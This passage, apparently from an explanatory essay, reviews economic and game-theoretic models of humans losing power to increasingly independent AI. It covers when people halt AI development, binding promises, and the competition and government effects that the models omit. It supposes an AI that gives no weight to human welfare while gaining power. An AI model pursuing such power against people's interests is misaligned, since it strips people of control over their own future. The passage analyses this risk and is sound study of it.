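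People could also use their influence now to secure it for later, for instance by obtaining binding promises from the side that is gaining power. Mohseni gives an example in which people can halt the development of more independent AI, and compares many possible states of the world afterwards. When the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and can't bind itself, people halt in 65% of these states even though both sides could have done better by continuing. Raising the weight to 0.8 increases this to 86%, because people are already so well off that they have more to lose. At a weight of 0.998 or more, these wasteful halts never happen. A binding promise would prevent all of them, but someone must be able to enforce it against a party that keeps getting stronger. If that party is the owners of loyal AI, the enforcer would have to be a state whose own agents also answer to everyone else.

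### What the models take as given

None of these models derives how fast people's position changes. In Mohseni's illustration, independence rises along a path he chose. Park and colleagues hold the AI's ability constant, and Lo and Zhao take the productivity of AI's investment in its own recovery as given. Without a speed, nobody knows how soon anyone will reach 0.85 or 0.9.

They also leave out the competition that Kulveit worried about, in which many people, firms and states each have loyal agents of different strengths and compete repeatedly. Mohseni mostly treats all of humanity as one party, while the skill equations describe a population with no rivals. To predict Nadia's and Leo's positions after fifty contests, a contest model would need to include what the winner does with the prize. Nadia, whose pages cost less, could extend her lead by spending the prize on better agents, but that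 lead may disappear if Leo can buy the same agents a year later for a tenth of the price.

The models also leave out votes, taxes and inheritance. A citizen without wages or land may still have a vote, and a government could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. But citizens could also lose influence over their government. Mohseni cites research finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. The models do not determine which would happen, because none includes a government that people can replace.
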